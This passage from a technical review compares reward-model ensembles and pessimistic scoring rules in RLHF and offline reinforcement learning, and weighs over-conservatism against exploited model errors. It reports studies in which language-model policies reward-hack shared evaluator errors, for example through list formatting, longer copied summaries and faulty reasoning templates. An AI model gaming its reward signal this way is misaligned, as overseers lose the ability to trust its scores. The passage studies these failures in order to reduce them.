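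Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the policy's gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between the reward models during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy away from responses on which the models disagreed. But this measurement can't reveal responses that all five models overrate.

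The design also makes shared errors harder to detect. The gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores, so if it overrates long answers and the small models learn to do the same, the experiment counts long answers as good. The five reward models start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the initial values of their scoring layer and the order of the data.

### Errors that all the reward models share

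Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They tested whether the reward models in an ensemble need to differ in more than their fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then build an ensemble from five models with different pretraining runs, or from five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

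On held-out data from the training distribution, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. Their scores diverged once one of them was used to select responses. In a summarisation task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 under the model used for selection, by 1.96 under other models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 under models from other runs. A second model from the same run therefore shares part of the first one's error.

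The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original policy. With a single reward model, the share was 85.3%.

| Rule | Different pretraining seeds | Different fine-tuning seeds only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

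Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed under every rule. The plain mean was best in both columns, so the cautious rules gave no gain here. With the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty were slightly ahead of the mean on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that random variation between models matters more at this size, but they found the minimum inferior overall.

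Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. The scores below come from the larger reward model on a dialogue task, where the policy trained against the smallest reward models. Halving the KL coefficient lets the policy move further from where it started.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
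| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell, but the ensembles with different pretraining seeds held up best. The penalty helped slightly with one kind of ensemble and hurt with the other. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, all five scores rose when the coefficient was halved. The increase is only partly reassuring because the evaluating model was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more reward hacking.

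Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had learned in training. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses were lists. After a policy was trained against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of its responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the source. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Policies trained against individual reward models showed the same patterns.

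Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Worst-case and soft rules on newer models

The 2023 experiments used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares the same rules using newer judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers, and a panel of five judges chose one answer per question. For 44 of the questions, at least one answer was correct. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer 13 times, the plain mean 12 times, and the best single judge nine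 times.

A difference of one question is too small to show which rule is better, and with so few correct answers available, the test could have missed a moderate advantage. The result does show that using the minimum doesn't always bring a large gain. Both cautious rules also overstated the quality of their selected answer, relative to the other answers to the same question, by more than the mean did.

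Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its judges share. If five judges each give a response 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with a shared error of 3. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a human rating.

How much a panel helps depends on the correlation ρ between its judges' errors. J judges with equally large errors are worth

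J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policies trained on the mean reward. If the reward models' errors average out, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is best under the biased mean.

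*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an example of this failure. A policy trained on the combined judgement of several language models at first became more accurate on GSM8K, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had learned templates of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. Taking the minimum of the evaluators' scores would have blocked any template that even one evaluator rejected, but the experiment did not include this.

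Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, repeated much of Coste and colleagues' PPO experiment on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with four reward models per ensemble and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Their method trains one reward model with several internal expert networks, then merges them into a single network. It generally earned higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, though its weakest version beat the mean only sometimes. The three ensemble rules were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of helpfulness, at 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6%, but this is weak evidence of how they behave under optimisation.

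None of these comparisons shows a clear advantage for the minimum over a soft rule, and none uses models near the current frontier. Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum over rewards inferred from several trained policies, while *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts λ times an uncertainty estimate from the reward in best-of-n sampling. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) is closer to RAMBO's adversarial training. It fine-tunes the reward model to give the policy's responses low scores while fitting the human comparisons, which removes the need for an ensemble.

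### Abstaining or asking a stronger judge

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has the closest counterpart to a halt state. It adds an abstention action to the language model's vocabulary, which stops the response, triggers a fallback such as a refusal, and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. A halt also has a fixed value, but here the policy chooses when to stop instead of being forced to by an uncertainty threshold. The reward is positive, so abstaining is worthwhile whenever continuing has a lower expected reward, whereas the halt in MOReL is meant to be the worst outcome available.

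*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty as a trigger for getting a better score. A fast reward model compares most pairs of responses during training, and pairs with high uncertainty go to a slower, stronger language model that acts as a judge. For the same number of calls to the stronger judge, this was significantly more accurate on reward-model benchmarks than sending pairs at random. The stronger judge adds new information, which neither a minimum nor a penalty can do. However, a pair that the reward model misjudges with low uncertainty never reaches the stronger judge.

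### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Coste and colleagues found that a small KL penalty during training helped. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to a reference policy in an earlier, offline stage made later reward hacking worse.

In the offline stage, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient in DPO controls how strongly the policy is held to the reference model. They used three values, 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, derived from how strongly the reference model favoured one response over the other in the preference data.

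In the online stage, each of the three policies answered GSM8K questions and trained on the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. These had learned from resampled versions of a general preference dataset. Sahoo and colleagues tracked the "Goodhart gap":

gap = current proxy reward/starting proxy reward − current accuracy/starting accuracy,

where the proxy reward is the ensemble's mean score. If the proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.5 while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, the gap is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Their measure of total damage, AUGC, is the area under the gap curve, counting only the parts above zero.

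| DPO coefficient | AUGC | Mean disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with the coefficient, and Sahoo and colleagues report this as a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. But there are only three data points, and three unrelated numbers fall in ascending order one time in six, so the ranking alone can't support that p-value. The table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs. Sahoo and colleagues also fit a three-parameter curve to the three points and derive a safe limit of 1.082 for the coefficient. As they acknowledge, such a curve can pass exactly through three points whatever the underlying relationship.

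The measure itself is a bigger problem. The gap was negative for most of training, and in the run with the lowest coefficient it reached about −3 million. The paper interprets a negative gap as the proxy overestimating true performance, but by its own definition a negative gap means that accuracy has grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. The extreme value may come from the formula adding about 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would count as a three-million-fold improvement. Almost any correct answer would then push the gap far below zero, and AUGC would record no damage at those steps, so one unlucky first batch could make the least cautious policy look safe.

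The proposed mechanism is that strong caution makes responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data, and the policy then exploits the resulting disagreement. The measurements support little of this. Variety, measured as entropy, was nearly the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy's responses were closer to the training data. Disagreement did rise with the coefficient, by 16% overall. The appendix proves that a higher coefficient can't lower entropy in the idealised case, which is the opposite of the proposition the proof is meant to support.

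The online stage also differed between the three policies. Its KL penalty grew with the DPO coefficient, so the most cautious policy also had a stronger KL penalty online, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The reward models are much smaller than the policy, come from the same model family and were trained on general preferences instead of maths, so larger or more specialised reward models might behave differently.

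Even if the result holds up, it is about staying close to a reference policy, not worst-case scoring. Sahoo and colleagues used the three-model ensemble to compute a mean reward and measure disagreement, but never subtracted that disagreement or took the lowest score. If the policy was exploiting responses that fooled only some of the reward models, taking the minimum or penalizing variance should reduce the damage. Testing this would require repeating the online stage from the same three policies with each scoring rule, using one KL coefficient throughout and several runs per setting.

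## Measuring what too much caution costs

Over-conservatism is the return a policy loses because its training treated accurate or worthwhile options as unknown. The delivery robot loses 5 this way when a threshold of 0.05 rules out route A, which is sound, and the robot stands still. It loses 10 when a threshold of 0.5 lets it take route C, but that loss comes from overestimation and calls for a lower threshold, not a higher one.

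A low real return doesn't show which of the two has happened. They can be separated by splitting the shortfall into three parts. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the learned one. Then

real(π*) − real(π̂) = [real(π*) − imagined(π*)] + [imagined(π*) − imagined(π̂)] + [imagined(π̂) − real(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which training underrates the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the learned one. The middle bracket is zero or negative if the optimiser has done its job. With a halt worth −100, the robot's two failures look like this:

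| Threshold | Choice | Best policy underrated by | Middle term | Learned policy overrated by | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 0 | −5 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.05 | D | 110 | −105 | 0 | 5 |

In the second row, the model predicts a return of 5 and the robot earns 5. Comparing predicted with real return can reveal exploitation, but it can't detect over-conservatism, because a robot that stands still earns exactly the predicted return. A score that falls as a safeguard tightens doesn't prove over-conservatism either, since NEUBAY's scores fell under a stricter cut-off while its value estimates were far too high.

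According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), choosing the action with the highest lower bound loses at most the uncertainty about the best action, but that loss can still be large. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and is correctly estimated, but with an uncertainty of 6, so its lower bound is 4. A familiar action worth 7 with an uncertainty of 1 has a lower bound of 6, so it is chosen instead. Caution therefore loses 3, and more data on the best action would remove that loss.

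### How much return a halt can give up

With a halt state, plenty of data and a perfect optimiser, Theorem 1 bounds the remaining loss by 2Rmax/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ], where T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 200 × E[0.99ᵀ].

| Best policy enters unknown territory at | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | 200 |
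| Step 10 | 181 |
| Step 100 | 73 |
| Step 500 | 1.3 |
| Never | 0 |

Using the average entry time can give the wrong allowance. If the best policy enters at step 20 in half its episodes and at step 980 in the rest, the average is step 500, but the allowance is 82, not the 1.3 it would be if every entry came at step 500. The early entries account for nearly all of it because discounting has barely reduced what follows them.

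The actual loss is often much smaller than this worst case. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per step, and at step 100 the robot could turn onto a familiar road where it earns 0.8. Taking that road reduces its discounted return by 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰/0.01, or about 3.7.

Kidambi and colleagues also relate the loss to d, the share of its discounted time that the best policy spends in unknown territory, which gives a limit of 2Rmax·d/(1−γ)². If the policy enters unknown territory at step 100 and leaves after one step, both formulas give 73. If it enters at step 100 and stays, the first formula still gives 73, but the second gives 7,320, which is useless. The first formula is better because a halt penalizes only the first entry.

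The corridor example by Kidambi and colleagues shows how much of this loss no offline method can avoid. Every policy learned from its data falls short by at least

Rmax/(4(1−γ)²) × ε/log(1/(1−γ)),

where ε is an upper limit on the share of discounted time that the best policy spends outside the data. At γ = 0.99 the result covers values of ε up to 0.00217, for which the unavoidable loss is about 1.2. The upper limit for the same ε is about 43. The two bounds match up to constants and a logarithm, but here they differ by a factor of 37. The proof therefore leaves open whether a less cautious method could recover most of the 43.

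Kidambi and colleagues compared random with partially trained data on the other three robots as well as Hopper.

| Robot | Return, random data | Return, partially trained data |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

Using random data reduced the return by between 35% (on Hopper) and 73% (on Ant). The halt doesn't explain all of the loss, because a model trained only on flailing also predicts running poorly. Ant's result looks like excessive caution, since its standard deviation over five runs was only 3. The standard Ant task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so standing still would return about 1,000.

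### A bandit with an untried arm

The lower bound applies to policies fixed before deployment, but an agent with memory can also use what happens to it afterwards. Ni, Derman and colleagues, who developed NEUBAY, illustrate the difference in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a two-armed bandit, where each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time. The agent gets 100 pulls, and the recorded data contain only pulls of arm 0.

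An ensemble trained on these data consistently estimated arm 0's reward at about 0.5, but its estimates for arm 1 had about ten times the spread. A penalty of λu is therefore about ten times as large for arm 1, and with a large enough λ the agent pulls arm 0 every time, however high arm 1's true reward is.

The other agent trains as NEUBAY does, without a penalty, on an ensemble in which arm 1 is better than arm 0 in some members and worse in others. It learns to try arm 1 briefly and then commit to the better arm. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when arm 1 was really worse, and clearly more when arm 1 was better.

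In a simplified version, suppose arm 1 gives a reward either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. The penalised agent earns 50 on average in both cases. An agent that tries arm 1 five times, and keeps it if it gives a reward at least three times, earns about 90 in the good case and 48 in the bad one. That is about 40 more than the penalised agent, or about 2 less.

This only works if a bad pull loses little. If the bad version of arm 1 broke the machine on the first pull and ended all earnings, an agent that tried arm 1 would average 45, less than the 50 it could have earned by avoiding that arm.

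Ni and colleagues also prove that on some datasets, averaging over models beats optimizing for the worst case by a definite margin. But the step showing that the cautious policy falls short applies to any fixed policy estimated from the same data. The proof therefore doesn't isolate the effect of caution, and the bandit is more convincing evidence that too much caution hurts performance.

### What a penalty did to NEUBAY

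Ni and colleagues tested caution on larger tasks by adding a soft penalty to NEUBAY and leaving everything else unchanged. They divided u by its average over the recorded data, so λ = 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at a step with average uncertainty. The table covers the same tasks as their truncation experiment.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
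| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, λ = 0.2 looks harmless only because Hopper with medium-quality data rose from 54.2 to 105.8. The other eleven datasets fell by 4.4 points on average. Two other tasks gained from a penalty, each at a different λ. Hopper with random data rose from 24.5 to 48.2 at λ = 0.04, and the robot hand that learns to turn a pen from human demonstrations rose from 20.8 to 35.9 at λ = 1. Taking the best of the five settings for each D4RL locomotion dataset would raise the average to 86.8, though some of that gain would be luck (the optimizer's curse).

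In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty removed most of the performance. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's failures there to limited exploration as well as the wall contacts. The sparse reward probably makes a penalty more harmful. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37 at the start. Walking there through places of average uncertainty subtracts 2.5 in penalties at λ = 0.04, so a robot that stays where uncertainty is low may get a higher return. Reaching the goal also ends the episode and stops the penalties, which might explain the partial recovery at λ = 5.

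The sweep probably exaggerates how much caution lowers returns because, as in their truncation experiment, Ni and colleagues did not retune the other settings when they changed λ. Over-conservatism is a natural explanation when a stronger penalty lowers the score, but it remains an inference because they report only real returns for the sweep.

### Where the data make caution expensive

The D4RL locomotion results show a clear pattern when grouped by the policy that produced the data. Each figure is an average over the three robots.

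| Data | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Lost at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 79% |
| Mixed | 94.0 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 51.2 | 46% |
| Medium | 79.7 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 16% |
| Medium-expert | 114.9 | 114.1 | 110.0 | 104.6 | 9% |

When half the data come from an expert, a policy that stays close to the data still does well, so a penalty 25 times too strong reduces its return only slightly. With random data, the same penalty removes most of the return, because almost all good actions differ from typical recorded behaviour. The bandit example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

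How much caution hurts performance depends on a dataset's coverage as well as its quality. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets into three groups and compared NEUBAY, which uses no penalty, with published methods that are mostly cautious. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 low-quality datasets and five of the seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. When a narrow dataset comes from a fairly good policy, that policy is a safe default and the model has little basis for predicting anything else, so caution gives the most protection there while reducing performance the least.

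The cautious method VIPO outscored NEUBAY, which avoids a penalty, averaging 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion and 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL locomotion. The agent's ability to adapt doesn't explain most of NEUBAY's locomotion scores, since a version without memory scored 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, where it slightly beat the full agent. In AntMaze, where the agent has to learn the maze's layout, removing memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

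The right amount of caution also depends on what the policy will have to do later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from one that maximises predicted return to one that minimises uncertainty, then continues training in the real environment. The most cautious policy did best on the task that produced the data, but the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the dynamics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four other settings. No single λ chosen offline would have suited both cases, so the paper's method, HiP3, keeps several policies and chooses among them at each real step according to the current state. This requires real interaction, and the reward hacking that Sahoo and colleagues observed suggests that extra caution beforehand isn't necessarily the safer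 start.

### When cautious rollouts narrow the training data

A penalty affects the policy's training data as well as its final choice, because the policy generates the imagined steps it learns from. Once it avoids an uncertain region, it stops generating steps there, and its value network has little chance to learn that the region offers high reward.

*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies on HalfCheetah with medium-quality data, one trained with MOPO's uncertainty penalty and one with a bonus for uncertainty. The penalized policy's actions stayed closer to the recorded actions. The paper also used a toy world in which the recorded data covered only a diagonal band across a square, and the high rewards were in the far corner, where uncertainty was also high. The policy trained with MOPO never reached that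 corner.

Their method, ORPO, uses two policies:

1. A rollout policy trains on r + λᵒu, where λᵒ sets a bonus for uncertainty, and generates imagined steps.
2. The algorithm replaces the reward of each of these steps with the penalised one, r − λu.
3. The output policy trains on the relabelled steps, its own penalised rollouts and the recorded data. The designer deploys only this policy.

The output policy is therefore trained on more of the uncertain region but is still penalized for going there. In the toy world, it reached the high rewards and avoided the low ones. Across twelve D4RL datasets, the average score rose from 50.8 with MOPO to 67.5, and scores improved on eleven of them. On Hopper with random data, the score dropped from 31.7 to 9.2, perhaps because unfamiliar actions tend to make Hopper fall, which ends the episode and makes most of the extra rollouts useless.

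The size of the gain depends on a weak baseline, since other published tables give a tuned MOPO about 70 on the same benchmark. ORPO also trains its output policy with a different algorithm, although Zhai and colleagues report a separate comparison that controls for this, and optimistic rollouts still did better. The result was more striking on a harder version of the jumping task, which used data from a random policy and a reward that penalised unhealthy postures. MOPO averaged −1,882, and Zhai and colleagues describe its policy as "too conservative to run". ORPO averaged 4,868.

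Most of the benefit seems to come from relaxing the penalty during rollouts, and little from the bonus itself. The next table shows results for different values of λᵒ, where a negative value penalizes the rollout policy.

| λᵒ | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random data | 27.7 | 39.1 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 26.0 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 43.7 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

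A small penalty did about as well as a small bonus. A large penalty hurt performance on both robots, and on Walker2d even a bonus of 1 ruined it. A designer who suspects the method is too cautious can therefore try weakening the penalty used to generate rollouts before weakening the one used to score them.

### A procedure for measuring the cost

With a trusted simulator, or a real system on which failures are affordable, a designer can measure the cost directly.

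1. Choose five to eight levels of strictness, from no safeguard to one so strict that the policy only repeats recorded behaviour. Keep the data and models the same, but retune learning rates and similar settings at each level.
2. Train several policies at each level and record their real and imagined returns.
3. Record the share of imagined rollouts that the safeguard stops, and the step at which each one stops.
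4. Replay the stopped steps in the simulator. The share on which the model was accurate is the share of false alarms.
5. Retrain with a detector that lets those accurate steps through. The rise in real return is what the false alarms cost.

Step 5 matters because a false alarm hurts performance only when it blocks a better route. Even if 90% of the steps a safeguard stops were false alarms, performance wouldn't suffer if they all led to unrewarding parts of the yard. A soft penalty stops nothing, so the designer can instead record how much of the total penalty falls on accurate predictions and remove that part in step 5. Training one more policy directly in the simulator gives a ceiling on performance. Any remaining gap between that policy and the one from step 5 reflects missing data, model error or a weak optimiser.

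The designer then has to weigh the lost return against the harm from an exploited error. Suppose the delivery robot's sweep gives these invented results:

| Safeguard | Rollouts stopped | False alarms among stopped steps | Average real return | Runs with an exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 20% | 10 | 8% |
| Medium | 45% | 60% | 9 | 2% |
| Strict | 90% | 85% | 6 | 1% |

Let C be the damage from one exploited error, excluding any damage the reward already counts. The three levels are then worth 10 − 0.08C (loose), 9 − 0.02C (medium) and 6 − 0.01C (strict). The loose safeguard is best if C is below about 17, the medium one if C is between about 17 and 300, and the strict one if C is above 300. Average return alone would always favour the loose safeguard here. The same robot, with the same model and data, needs a different threshold if an error could injure a pedestrian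 than if it could only scratch a parcel.

### Tuning without real trials

Real return and the rate of exploited errors decide the matter, but a designer can't measure either without real trials, and imagined return can't replace them. Ni and colleagues list offline selection as future work and suggest validating policies across the ensemble of learned models, though that would miss any error the models share.

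Even a few trials may not be enough to rule out exploited errors. Confirming with 95% confidence that such an error occurs in no more than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without one. Those runs would still not reveal over-conservatism. We can see an exploited error when the robot drives into the ditch, but a robot that never tries the gate produces no evidence of what lies beyond it.

The recordings allow a partial check for false alarms. Ni and colleagues fed recorded actions into their models, compared the predicted states with the recorded ones, and plotted the errors against u with several thresholds marked. The loosest threshold, the largest u in the training data, reliably separated out the severe errors, even though the rank correlation between u and error was below 0.6 in five of 18 tests. A designer can use the same plot to count false alarms, which are the accurate predictions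 beyond each threshold. But the plotted errors build up over the rollout, so a late step may look inaccurate because of an earlier mistake.

The designer can also check how often the safeguard would stop the best recorded episodes. If it halts most of the top tenth by return, it would probably also penalize a good policy. A stronger test is to remove every recording of one area, such as the far side of the yard, retrain the models and see whether the safeguard rejects that area. The removed recordings show whether the predictions there were accurate and whether the area was worth visiting. This test only covers areas that someone has already driven through, which may be easier to predict than areas nobody has tried.
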